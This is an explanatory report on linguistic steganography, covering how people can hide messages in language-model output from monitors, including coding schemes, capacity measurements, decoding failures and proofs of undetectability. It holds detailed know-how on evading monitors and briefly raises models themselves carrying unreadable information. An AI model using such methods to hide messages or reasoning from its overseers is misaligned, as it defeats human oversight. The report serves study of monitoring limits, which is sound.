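# How people can use language models to hide messages from monitors, and how far the messages can be found

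## What a covert channel is, and where a language model comes in

A covert channel is a way of passing information that a system's rules do not intend or permit and its monitor does not see. People hid messages in letters and wax tablets long before computers, and they can now also hide them in the output of generative AI. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes fluent text on almost any subject, and nearly every sentence it produces could be replaced by many others that would do as well. A person who controls which sentence comes out can use that choice to encode a message. Most readers see only a recipe or a product review, while a recipient who knows the method can also read the hidden message. Generated images can carry hidden messages in the same way. Platforms, companies and regulators that monitor what models produce therefore need to know how much they can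 learn by reading it.

### Confined programs and prisoners' letters

Butler Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. A program forbidden to write files or send messages could still encode the data in the bill for its services, since the owner must get a copy. Lampson estimated that even a bill in a strictly limited format could leak a few bits or tens of bits. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, in a pattern that another program running at the same time can measure.

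Lampson sorted these leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and similar places that the program's owner can look into later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information, but the program abuses them. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine.

Under that strict wording, a message hidden in a chatbot's answer would not count, because an answer, like the bill, is supposed to carry information. The term has since widened, and *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for internet engineers, defines a covert channel as an "unintended or unauthorized" channel that lets two cooperating parties pass information against the system's security policy, without either of them exceeding the access they already have. The wider sense suits language models better, because the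 sender and recipient are usually both allowed to see the text, and only the hidden message breaks the rules.

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described the Prisoners' Problem, which researchers still use as a model of covert communication. Two accomplices in separate cells can write to each other only through a warden, who reads every letter. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery, but he insists on being able to understand everything they write. The prisoners want to plan an escape. A letter in cipher would give them away, so they have to hide the plan inside letters that seem to be about something else. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) adopts a cautious assumption from cryptography, that the warden knows the prisoners' method and lacks only the secret key they share.

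According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prison story to disguise a problem that was still classified, the verification of nuclear arms treaties, because he wanted academic researchers to work on it. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were supposed to report, for example, how many missiles a site held without revealing where they were. Each country therefore had to study how the other's sensors might secretly transmit more information than the treaty allowed.

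Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how the smuggling could work. The host country holds a key that decrypts every transmission, and it checks that the result is exactly the message it expected. Suppose two different ciphertexts both decrypt to that message. The host accepts either one, but the receiver reads the first as 0 and the second as 1. The host can find nothing improper in the message, because the extra bit lies in the choice of ciphertext. Hiding a message in generated text rests on the same idea, with sentences in place of ciphertexts.

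How much the prisoners can hide depends on what the warden may do. A passive monitor only reads, and raises the alarm if something looks wrong. An active monitor may also alter what passes through. Anderson and Petitcolas collected examples of active monitoring from the history of postal censorship. Censors deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments, and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor did not have to know whether the telegram held a code, because rewording it without changing its meaning was enough to spoil any message that depended on the exact words. In this case the reply also gave the correspondents away. An active monitor can therefore disrupt hidden messages without detecting them, but it also has to tamper with innocent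 mail, and innocent correspondents will tolerate only so much of that.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model generates text. The model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to one. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

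Suppose the text so far is "The weather in Oslo today is", and the model gives "cold" a probability of 1/2, "wet" 1/4, and "mild" and "clear" 1/8 each. (A real distribution covers far more tokens, though many systems discard the improbable ones and rescale the rest before picking one.) The program picks the next word at random, weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities for the token after that depend on which word it picked, so if it picked "cold", they fit a sentence about cold weather. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes the process as a tree, in which each node is the text written so far and each branch is a possible next token.

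Running the same prompt twice therefore usually gives two different texts, which often differ only in wording. "It's cold out, so take a coat" and "Take a coat, it's cold today" give the same advice, and neither would surprise anyone. This makes the monitor's task harder than that of the host country in Simmons's example, which knew exactly what message to expect. A chatbot's monitor has no single right text to compare an answer with, because the model might have produced many different texts, some more probable than others. Those probabilities make up the cover distribution, the pattern of ordinary, message-free output that a hidden message has to blend into.

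Entropy measures how much room such a range leaves. It is the average uncertainty of a random choice, in bits, and for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because an observer who guesses heads will usually be right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Suppose someone secretly decides how each coin lands, in front of an observer who knows how often heads should come up. With the fair coin, the sender can transmit one bit per toss, using heads for 1 and tails for 0, and if the message is an even mixture of ones and zeros, the tosses look exactly as they should. With the biased coin, the same code would produce tails half the time, and the observer would soon notice. To keep heads at nine in ten, the sender must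 use a slower code, which can average at most about 0.47 bits per toss. Entropy therefore limits the payload, the hidden message measured in bits, that a choice can carry undetected. In the Oslo example, the limit is 1.75 bits.

Real models vary a lot in how much choice they leave. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026), a paper about searching for better answers, shows that entropy governs how many next tokens are plausible enough to be worth trying. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this choice by the branching factor, the number of equally likely options that would give the same average entropy per token. They compared "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and behave well, mostly in the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The further training cut the branching factor to between a half and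 a fifth of its base-model value. At the start of an answer the drop could be much steeper, from about 12 to 1.2, or from roughly 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer went on.

These are older models, and the figures for current ones will differ. But the direction matters, because most people use assistants of the second kind, whose output is more predictable than its fluency suggests. That output can still vary enough to carry a short message. If the branching factor stayed at 1.2 for a hundred tokens, the length of a short paragraph, the model would in effect be choosing among some 80 million versions of the paragraph. That choice can encode 26 bits, enough for three characters of plain text, so a long message would need a long answer or many short ones.

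### Whose secret it is

A person can use a language model to hide a message. This person, the operator, may write the prompts, control the random draw on a private computer, or run the server from which other people get their answers. Hidden content can also originate with the model itself, for instance if training happened to favour outputs that carry information its developers cannot read. Researchers study that possibility too, but it raises separate questions about training and what goes on inside a model. This report covers only messages that people hide.

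The operator is using steganography, which means hiding the existence of a message by putting it inside something that looks ordinary. A text that carries such a message is called a stegotext. Steganography is easy to confuse with several similar practices.

Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists. That is often enough protection, but the use of encryption can itself reveal something. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of encrypted traffic between a soldier and a hostile government, which would make anyone suspicious. They also describe a British police force that encrypted its radio traffic, after which criminals noticed encrypted signals nearby and reacted to them. Encryption and hiding work well together, so a careful sender encrypts a message before hiding it.

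A watermark is a statistical mark that a provider puts into outputs so that it can later recognise them as its own, as some AI companies already do. The technique can be very close to steganography, but it is defeated differently. Steganography fails when an opponent notices the message, whereas a watermark may be common knowledge and fails only when somebody removes it or makes it useless. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a borderline case from the 1980s. Margaret Thatcher, angry at leaks of cabinet papers, apparently had the government's word processors programmed to encode their identity in the spacing between words, so that she could trace disloyal ministers. The mark was hidden from the ministers, as in steganography, but like a watermark it belonged to the people who ran the system and set its rules.

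Agreed code words require no technique. Two people decide beforehand that "the parcel has arrived" means "the meeting is on". This hides the existence of a message, as steganography does, but it can convey only the meanings they agreed on, whereas a steganographic method can carry any message short enough to fit.

A side channel leaks information that nobody means to send. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an attacker who infers a secret from such things as a program's running time, memory use or power use. A covert channel, in Shirey's definition, needs two parties who cooperate. The physical effect may be the same in both cases. The load on Lampson's machine is a covert channel if the program varies it on purpose for a listener, and a side channel if an attacker learns something from changes in load that the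 program wasn't using to send a message.

### Four cases

An encrypted block of characters that a user pastes into a chat is not a covert channel. Sending it may well break the rules, and Simmons's warden would certainly have stopped it, but the definition also requires that the monitor does not see the channel. The monitor cannot read the encrypted text but can hardly miss it, and may block it or ask what it is.

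Whether a channel is covert depends on the monitor as well as on the channel. Computer text, for example, can contain zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and a pattern of them between ordinary letters can spell out a message. This is a covert channel to a person reading the page, but a program that inspects the underlying characters can see them about as easily as the encrypted block, and can delete them. Yan and colleagues treat this as a formatting method that is, strictly speaking, outside linguistic steganography, since the wording does not change.

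When two people agree in advance on a phrase's hidden meaning, the phrase is a covert channel if the rules forbid them to exchange that information. The channel is very narrow, since choosing one of eight agreed phrases conveys at most three bits. If the phrase fits its context, examining the text will not expose it, because the text is ordinary and only the agreement gives the phrase its hidden meaning. This method does not need a language model, so language models have not changed it.

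The provider's watermark is not a covert channel, even if users don't know about it, because the provider makes the rules for its own system, intends the mark and can read it. It would become one if an employee altered it to also carry customers' data to an outsider. The outputs might look the same, but they would contain a message that the provider had neither permitted nor seen.

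## How generated text can carry a hidden message

### Altering an existing text

Before language models could write fluently, people who wanted to hide a message in text usually altered an existing text. Some alterations keep the wording but change the spacing between words, the font, or the characters, replacing them with ones that look the same but have different computer codes. Others change the wording by swapping a word for a synonym, switching between British and American spellings, turning an active sentence into a passive one, or paraphrasing it. If two people agree that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1, every sentence where either word fits can carry one bit.

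Few sentences have much room for hidden data. "Large" can replace "big" in "a big house" but not in "my big brother", and many words have no synonym that fits. Hiding data in the choice between paraphrases takes a whole sentence for each choice. Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki (2017), in *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs*, put the capacity of earlier systems at one or two bits per sentence, or 2.8 bits per tweet for the best system designed for Twitter. At 2.8 bits per tweet, a ten-letter word stored at eight bits a letter would take nearly thirty tweets.

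Alterations also leave traces. A substitute is often slightly less natural than the word it replaces, and over a long text these odd choices become statistically detectable. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) describes such anomalies as a weakness of synonym substitution. Yan and colleagues add that statistical tests can detect unusual spacing and fonts, and that copying or converting a document often removes them. If the original text is public, a monitor can compare the two versions.

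### Letting the message choose the words

A language model can instead write a new text that encodes the message. Normally the program uses random numbers to pick each token. The operator can replace the random numbers with the bits of the message, as Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2025) did in *L2 · M = C2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*. The model still supplies the probabilities, but the message determines which of the possible tokens the program picks.

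In the Oslo example, suppose each of the four words that could follow "The weather in Oslo today is" gets a label made of bits, with shorter labels for the more probable words.

| Next word | Probability | Label | Bits carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| wet | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| mild | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| clear | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

If the message begins 10110…, the only label that matches its start is 10, so the next word is "wet". The model then computes new probabilities for the word after "wet", the possible words get new labels, and the remaining bits, 110…, determine which one comes next. A recipient who computes the same probabilities gets the same labels, sees "wet", and writes down 10. Only one label can match at each step because no label is the beginning of another.

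The words look ordinary as long as the bits look random. In a well-encrypted message, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it. Such a message begins with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each, so the four words turn up exactly as often as the model would have picked them. An unencrypted message would change these frequencies. In the usual computer code for English text, for example, every eight-bit character begins with a 0, so the most probable word would come up too often.

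On average, a word carries (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits. This equals the entropy of the choice, so the labels use all the available capacity. A monitor with the same model and prompt could also work out the labels and turn the text back into bits. But all text the model writes, with or without a hidden message, decodes to bits that look random, and without the key the monitor cannot tell an encrypted message from random bits.

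### Why real probabilities need a finer method

The example works neatly because each probability is a half, a quarter or an eighth. A one-bit label comes up half the time and a two-bit label a quarter of the time, but no label comes up 65% of the time. Real models produce probabilities such as 0.65 or 0.0137, which labels made of whole bits can match only roughly.

The mismatch is worst when one word is far more likely than the rest. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives an example in which the model puts nearly all the probability on the token "coli". Huffman coding, the standard way to assign such labels, still has to give "coli" a label of at least one bit, so a random message picks it only half the time. The other half of the time, the text continues with something the model would almost never have produced, which reveals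 that it carries a message.

Arithmetic coding avoids this by treating the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (2020) gives the example of the bits 101, which stand for one half plus one eighth, or 0.625. The four Oslo words divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches as long as their probabilities. "Cold" covers 0 to 0.5, "wet" 0.5 to 0.75, "mild" 0.75 to 0.875, and "clear" the rest. The number 0.625 falls in the stretch for "wet", so the next word is "wet". The possible words after "wet" then divide up its stretch in the same way, and the one whose part contains 0.625 comes next. Each word narrows the range in which the number can lie, until only one message fits.

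These stretches can have any length, so a word with a probability of 0.65 gets 65% of the line. A word with a probability of 0.99 narrows the range by only a hundredth, so it carries about one seventieth of a bit. Pang and Bai (2026) describe a related method that works by elimination in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*. Both sides keep a list of messages that are still possible, and each token rules out those that would have led to a different token. A token with a probability of 0.9 rules out only about a tenth of the list, but these reductions add up over a long text.

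Arithmetic coding still leaves a small error in how often each word is chosen. A 16-bit message can take only 65,536 values, and Yan and Murawaki calculate that 42,599 of these, a share of about 0.650009, would select a word with a probability of 0.65. A longer message reduces the error, but the error grows again as the range narrows. Newer methods, including theirs, remove the error by mixing in random numbers that both sides derive from a shared key. The security proofs in the next section rely on this step.

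### From recurrent networks to large language models

Fang and colleagues built one of the first systems to hide messages with a neural network. They used a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time and was then the state of the art in text generation. They divided the vocabulary at random into groups and assigned each group a block of bits. At each step, the system chose the most probable word from the group that matched the next bits of the message. With four groups, each word carried two bits, so a tweet of average length could hold 32 bits, more than eleven times the capacity of the best system that altered existing text.

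The writing suffered because the group that the message required often contained no suitable word. One tweet that the researchers rated as average in quality read "i would rather marry a regular sunday!!" Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and higher values usually mean less natural writing. It rose from 135 with no hidden message to 381 at two bits per word and 833 at three.

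*Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* (2018) used words' probabilities to assign them labels, as in the Oslo example. In *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019) combined arithmetic coding with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had just released. Engineers knew arithmetic coding, then forty years old, as a way to compress a text into a short string of random-looking bits. Ziegler and colleagues ran it in reverse to turn random-looking bits into text. Yan and Murawaki credit a 2003 paper by Tri Van Le with first applying arithmetic coding to steganography.

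The resulting texts followed GPT-2's probabilities almost exactly, but people did not always find them convincing, because GPT-2's own writing was mediocre. The match was closest at about four bits per word. Human judges found the sentences as plausible as real ones only at about one bit per word, after Ziegler and colleagues had made the output more predictable than GPT-2's normal writing. They expected better models to close this gap. Today's models write far better, so a text can follow their probabilities and still read well.

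The field has grown quickly since. In an August 2026 survey, Yan and colleagues map 148 methods, which either alter existing text or generate new text. They divide each group into three classes, with seventeen subclasses in all. The alteration classes differ by whether a method changes format, individual words or whole sentences, and the generation classes by whether its designers most wanted to improve security, efficiency or robustness (how reliably the recipient can recover the message). The survey also compares evaluations from 95 papers on generation, 36 of which date from 2025 or later. Earlier systems often had to train their own model, but most new methods since 2024 use existing language models without training them.

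### How much a text can hold

Researchers usually state capacity in bits per token, the length of the hidden message in bits divided by the number of tokens in the text. The table gives measurements from 2025 and 2026. The most recent come from *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026), which tested models in three languages.

| Measured by | Model | Text | Bits per token |
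|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2 | continuations of English web pages | 5.93 |
| Yan and Murawaki | OPT-1.3b | continuations of English web pages | 4.70 |
| Yan and Murawaki | Llama-2-7b | continuations of English web pages | 3.57 |
| Jiang | Llama-3.1-8B | continuations of English web pages | 3.52 |
| Jiang | Qwen3-8B-Base | continuations of Chinese web pages | 3.85 |
| Jiang | llm-jp-3-7.2b | continuations of Japanese web pages | 3.90 |
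| Gaure and colleagues | GPT-2 | a humorous story | about 2.8 |
| Gaure and colleagues | Llama 2 (7B) | a humorous story | about 0.9 |

The first three figures nearly equal the entropy of the models' choices. On GPT-2, earlier methods that preserve the probabilities exactly used between 39% and 97% of the entropy, and Yan and Murawaki used practically all of it. Better coding can therefore add very little, and the amount of information a text can hide now depends mainly on how predictable the text is.

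Predictability also largely explains the low figure in the last row. Gaure and colleagues asked for a story in the style of a Shakespeare play and excluded the least probable tokens. Llama 2's choices then had an average entropy of only about 1.15 bits, compared with 3.5 bits in Yan and Murawaki's test of a model of the same family and size. Gaure and colleagues also used a simple scheme that leaves some of the available capacity unused. It divides the possible tokens into two groups with nearly equal total probability, uses one bit of the message to choose a group, and then tries to divide that group again. Where no even split exists, it hides nothing. Accepting less even splits would hide more but make the text easier to detect, and the figures in the table are for texts of 1,000 tokens with a low risk of detection.

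The models in the first six rows are all base models, not assistants. A message of 128 bits, or 16 characters of plain text, would take nearly 500 tokens at the 0.26 bits per token that Yang, Li and Holtzman's lowest branching factor implies, compared with 36 tokens at the table's rate for Llama-2-7b. *Shifting-Merging* (2025) reports a trend towards lower entropy in large models, and Pang and Bai likewise name large models' sharply peaked probabilities as a limit on capacity. High figures for small base models are therefore a poor guide to how much a modern chatbot's answer can hold.

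Capacity also varies widely within a single text. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on one word. If that word has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the rest, the choice has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. Famous quotations, standard legal phrases and much computer code consist largely of choices like this. Most of the payload therefore has to go where the text could plausibly continue in several ways, such as at the start of a sentence or in the choice of an adjective.

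A message takes up less room if the operator compresses it first. Ziegler and colleagues compressed English messages with the same language model that wrote the cover text, and found that the cover text was similar in length to the hidden message. In one example, three sentences warning Bob about an eavesdropper fit inside a short paragraph about North Korea. A more predictable model leaves less room in the cover text but should also compress the message further, so the two effects partly cancel out.

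### What can garble the message

To read the message, the recipient has to reconstruct every choice that the operator's program faced. This usually requires the same model, the same prompt and the full set of probabilities for every token. Pang and Bai assume that both sides have all of these, and Yan and colleagues find that most methods depend on similar access. Users of commercial chatbots often see only the finished text, so both sides usually need an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Running such a model takes more computing power as models grow.

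The sender and recipient also need to share a prompt. Reusing the same one makes all their texts similar in topic and style, but changing it each time means sending the new prompt by another route, which also needs protection. Some researchers have tried to loosen these requirements. Yan and colleagues describe a 2024 method that works through a chatbot's ordinary interface, using sets of keywords instead of token probabilities, and a 2025 method in which only the sender needs the model. They consider both approaches underexplored.

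The same model may produce slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. Computers round their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can differ between machines or with the number of requests a server is handling. Berk Atil and colleagues reported in 2025 that the probabilities of hosted models vary even when the request is identical, and Yan and colleagues count this among the field's main unsolved problems. An ordinary user would rarely notice the differences. But if a message is represented as a point on a line, the point may lie so close to the border between two words that a slight shift of the border makes the recipient decode the wrong bits.

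Jiang deals with this by having both sides calculate in the same fixed order, which is possible on private computers but not on someone else's server. Jiang also points to STEALTH, a method that William Fleshman published in 2026. It adds an error-correcting code, extra bits that let the recipient repair some mistakes, and can tolerate small differences in the probabilities.

The recipient gets text, not tokens, which creates a separate problem. As *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) explains, a model's vocabulary contains common words whole and builds rarer ones from fragments. Different tokens can therefore spell the same word. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives the example of "nobody". The operator's program may have produced it as "no" followed by "body",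 but the recipient's program splits the text again and treats "nobody" as a single token, so it decodes one choice instead of two. According to *ReTokSync* (2026), the few wrong bits this causes do less harm than the loss of synchronisation. The recipient's later calculations may follow a different sequence of tokens from the operator's, and the rest of the message can become unreadable.

In most of the tests that Yan and Murawaki ran in 2025, mismatches affected fewer than one token in 200, but longer texts were more likely to contain one. With models for English, Japanese and Chinese, they found a mismatch in 10% to 18% of texts of 100 tokens, and in 34% to 66% of texts of 400 tokens. When they hid 128-bit messages without correcting for mismatches, about 5% to 10% of the messages came out wrong.

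An operator could exclude every token that might cause confusion, but this changes the probabilities, and a monitor might detect the change. Jiang calculated how much message capacity is lost by leaving the probabilities intact. In one example, the model has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of producing "week" and then "end", which the recipient would read as "weekend". Ruling this out completely requires the shared key to determine in advance whether the word may stop at "week". Because the message doesn't determine that decision, the decision cannot carry any of its bits, however rarely the confusion would occur.

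In Jiang's tests, decisions of this kind accounted for 7% to 9% of the entropy. Jiang also proved that a method cannot avoid this loss of capacity if it preserves the probabilities exactly, never fails, works with any model, and runs the model only on the tokens it produces. For English, the correction lowered the capacity from 3.79 to 3.52 bits per token. The recipient recovered all 1,800 messages with the correction, but without it failed to recover 23 of 600 in English, 67 of 600 in Chinese and 72 of 600 in Japanese. In most of these failures, the recipient's program returned the wrong bits without warning. Someone can deliberately cause similar damage by rewording the text, a defence discussed in a later section.

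The end of a text can also look wrong. If the program stops as soon as it has hidden the last bit, the text may break off in the middle of a sentence or even a word. One of Ziegler and colleagues' samples ends with "even that is disputed by k". Yan and colleagues say that experiments still usually stop this way and that the result is obviously unnatural. Jiang's results do not show how conspicuous a text would be if it ended when the message did, because Jiang set the length of every text in advance.

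## What "undetectable" means, and what the proofs promise

A hidden message is undetectable if texts that carry hidden messages occur with the same probabilities as texts that don't, or with probabilities so close that a monitor cannot exploit the difference. Cryptographers have defined this precisely in two ways. Christian Cachin's 1998 definition measures the difference between the probabilities, and its guarantee holds even against a monitor with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) counts only differences that a monitor could find in a realistic amount of time. Several methods now meet one of these standards with real language models, assuming that the ordinary text in the channel comes from the same model.

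### How far apart two kinds of text are

Cachin compared two probability distributions. The cover distribution P gives the probability of every possible ordinary text, and Q gives the probability of every possible stegotext. The KL divergence between them is

D = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all texts x. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) shows how strongly the text x points to an innocent sender, the logarithm expresses that evidence in bits, and the sum gives its average over ordinary texts. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical. A system is ε-secure if its divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, work with the same model, in which a passive monitor knows the cover distribution but not the key.

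The divergence limits every possible detector, however clever. A detector boils each text down to a verdict, and such processing cannot increase the divergence. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, uses this fact to bound a detector's errors. If a is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of stegotexts that the detector misses, then

a log₂(a / (1 − b)) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a) / b) ≤ ε.

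If a detector never raises a false alarm, a is zero and the inequality reduces to log₂(1/b) ≤ ε, so the detector misses a fraction of at least 2^(−ε) of the messages. In a perfectly secure system, ε is zero, and the inequality forces a to equal 1 − b. Any detector then flags stegotexts exactly as often as innocent texts, so an alarm gives no evidence of a hidden message.

Suppose a model chooses between two words, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, each time it writes a word. A crude scheme uses the first word for 0 and the second for 1, so an encrypted message produces them equally often. The divergence per word is

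0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits.

This is tiny, but the choices are independent, so their divergences add up. The table's third column gives the limit for a detector with no false alarms. The last three columns describe a simple detector that counts how often the rarer word appears.

| Words | Total divergence (bits) | Minimum missed with no false alarms | Simple detector flags the text if the rarer word occurs | Its false alarms | Its misses |
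|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 82% | 7 times or more | 5.5% | 83% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 13% | 49 times or more | 4.2% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 2 in a billion | 450 times or more | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The third column is a lower bound, and a real detector may do much worse. In this example, an innocent sender could produce any sequence of the two words by chance, however rarely, so a detector that never raised a false alarm could never flag anything. Once the monitor accepts a few false alarms, counting works if the text is long enough, since it is almost useless on ten words but almost infallible on a thousand.

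A monitor can also combine evidence from separate texts. If the monitor can tell that ten 100-word messages come from the same sender, they expose the crude scheme as thoroughly as one 1,000-word message. Each new message therefore makes a sender with an imperfect scheme easier to catch.

### The square-root law

Such a sender could use the crude scheme for only a fraction f of the words and let the model choose the rest normally. The first word then has a probability of 0.6 − 0.1f, and for small f the divergence is about 0.03f² bits per word. Because f is squared, halving the fraction cuts the evidence in each word to a quarter. Over n words the divergence totals about 0.03nf² bits. To keep it at about 0.3 bits, the level of the ten-word message, the sender must choose f so that nf² stays at 10. A text of 1,000 words can then hide 100 bits and a text of 100,000 words can hide 1,000, so making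 the text a hundred times longer increases the payload only tenfold.

This is the square-root law of steganographic capacity. For a fixed risk of detection, the payload an imperfect system can carry grows only with the square root of the cover's size. Ross Anderson suspected something similar in 1996, writing that more covertext gives the warden better statistics and that the safe rate of hiding "might even tend to zero". Ker says he conjectured the law in 2005 and first proved a version of it in 2006.

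In his dissertation, Tomas Filler gives a short proof for covers made of independent bits, similar to the calculation above. If f shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, a monitor who counts bits will eventually make almost no errors. If f shrinks faster than 1/√n, the divergence tends to zero. With the best possible coding, the payload can grow slightly faster, as √n times the logarithm of n, because the choice of which places to alter can also carry information. This is still a vanishing share of the cover. The sender and recipient also need a shared key that determines where the payload is hidden, and Ker found that this key must grow at least in proportion to the payload.

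Independent bits are a poor model of anything people send. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested the law on images with three real hiding methods. One of these experiments, which the 2009 paper reprints, measured the largest payload that kept a detector's error rate at 10% or 25%. This payload grew in proportion to the image size raised to the power of about 0.53, close to the 0.5 that the law predicts.

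The theorem does not apply directly to language models. It assumes that the sender alters the elements of an existing cover independently of one another, whereas a language model writes a new text in which each word can depend on everything before it. But evidence still accumulates if a method leaves a steady divergence in each token. The total grows with the length of the text, so a sender who wants to keep the risk of detection constant has to hide less per token in longer texts.

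How much this matters depends on the size of the error. In Yan and Murawaki's arithmetic coding example, rounding causes a divergence of less than a billionth of a bit, so a monitor would have to see almost four billion such choices to accumulate one bit of evidence. Errors later in a message can be larger, but the example shows that imperfect schemes range from those a monitor could detect within a page to those it could not detect in a lifetime of reading. If the divergence is zero, the law no longer applies, and the payload can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

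### A monitor with limited computing power

A perfectly secure system in Cachin's sense needs an encrypted message whose bits are exactly random. One way to produce these bits is to combine the message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. In practice, people share a short key and use a program to stretch it into a long string of bits that only look random. A monitor with unlimited computing power could try every possible short key, so any guarantee for such a system depends on the monitor's computing power.

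Hopper and colleagues describe detection as a game. The warden first samples as many ordinary messages as it likes. It then gets access to either an encoder that hides whatever messages the warden submits or a dummy that ignores them and returns ordinary text of the same length, and it has to guess which one it has. Its advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "encoder" when facing the encoder and when facing the dummy. The system is secure if no efficient warden without the key can do noticeably better than chance. Formally, the warden's advantage must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length as the key grows. This standard is demanding because even a warden who chose the hidden message must fail to detect it.

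They proved that an old and simple method meets this standard. The shared key defines a function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible block of text, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, the encoder draws a block of ordinary text and sends it if the function gives 1. Otherwise it draws a second block and sends that one, whatever its value. Because the encoder never rejects a second draw, every block still appears with its ordinary probability. Up to about three bits in eight may come out wrong, so the method needs an error-correcting code to repair them.

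The security proof is a reduction, the usual form of argument in cryptography. Hopper and colleagues show how to turn any warden that detects the messages into a program that distinguishes the keyed function from a truly random one, with the same advantage over guessing. If cryptographers are right that no efficient program can do this, then no efficient warden can detect the messages. They also showed that secure steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist, that is, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Ordinary encryption depends on the same assumption, so a mathematical breakthrough that made secure steganography impossible would also break ordinary encryption.

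The result requires each block to offer more than one bit of entropy, even in the worst case. It also requires the sender to have a perfect source of ordinary text from which to draw repeatedly under identical circumstances. Hopper and colleagues call this source the weakest point of all their constructions. They note that if the source is a person, the draws may not be independent, and a real warden would exploit that.

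### Proofs for real language models

A language model is much closer to the source they needed. It can produce any number of independent continuations of the same text, and it also gives the probability of each next token. *Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) builds on this and also deals with the entropy condition. If the keyed function assigns the wrong bit to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", drawing again will not help. Meteor instead hides the message in the random numbers that select the tokens. It masks the next bits of the message with fresh pseudorandom bits and uses the result as the random number. The recipient, who runs the same model, sees which token was selected and can narrow down the random number. An unpredictable token reveals several bits of it and "Paris" reveals practically none, so the number of message bits sent per token rises and falls with the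 entropy.

Kaptchuk and colleagues prove that, even if the model is public, an efficient monitor cannot tell Meteor's output from the model's ordinary output unless it can tell the scheme's pseudorandom bits from random ones. But a proof covers a scheme as specified, and a program may depart from the specification, for instance by rounding probabilities. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues estimated how far the output of several working programs diverged from the model's distribution. Their own method's divergence was close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision, while those of Meteor and arithmetic coding were many orders of magnitude larger. Yan and colleagues also list Meteor among the provably secure methods that do not preserve the distribution exactly.

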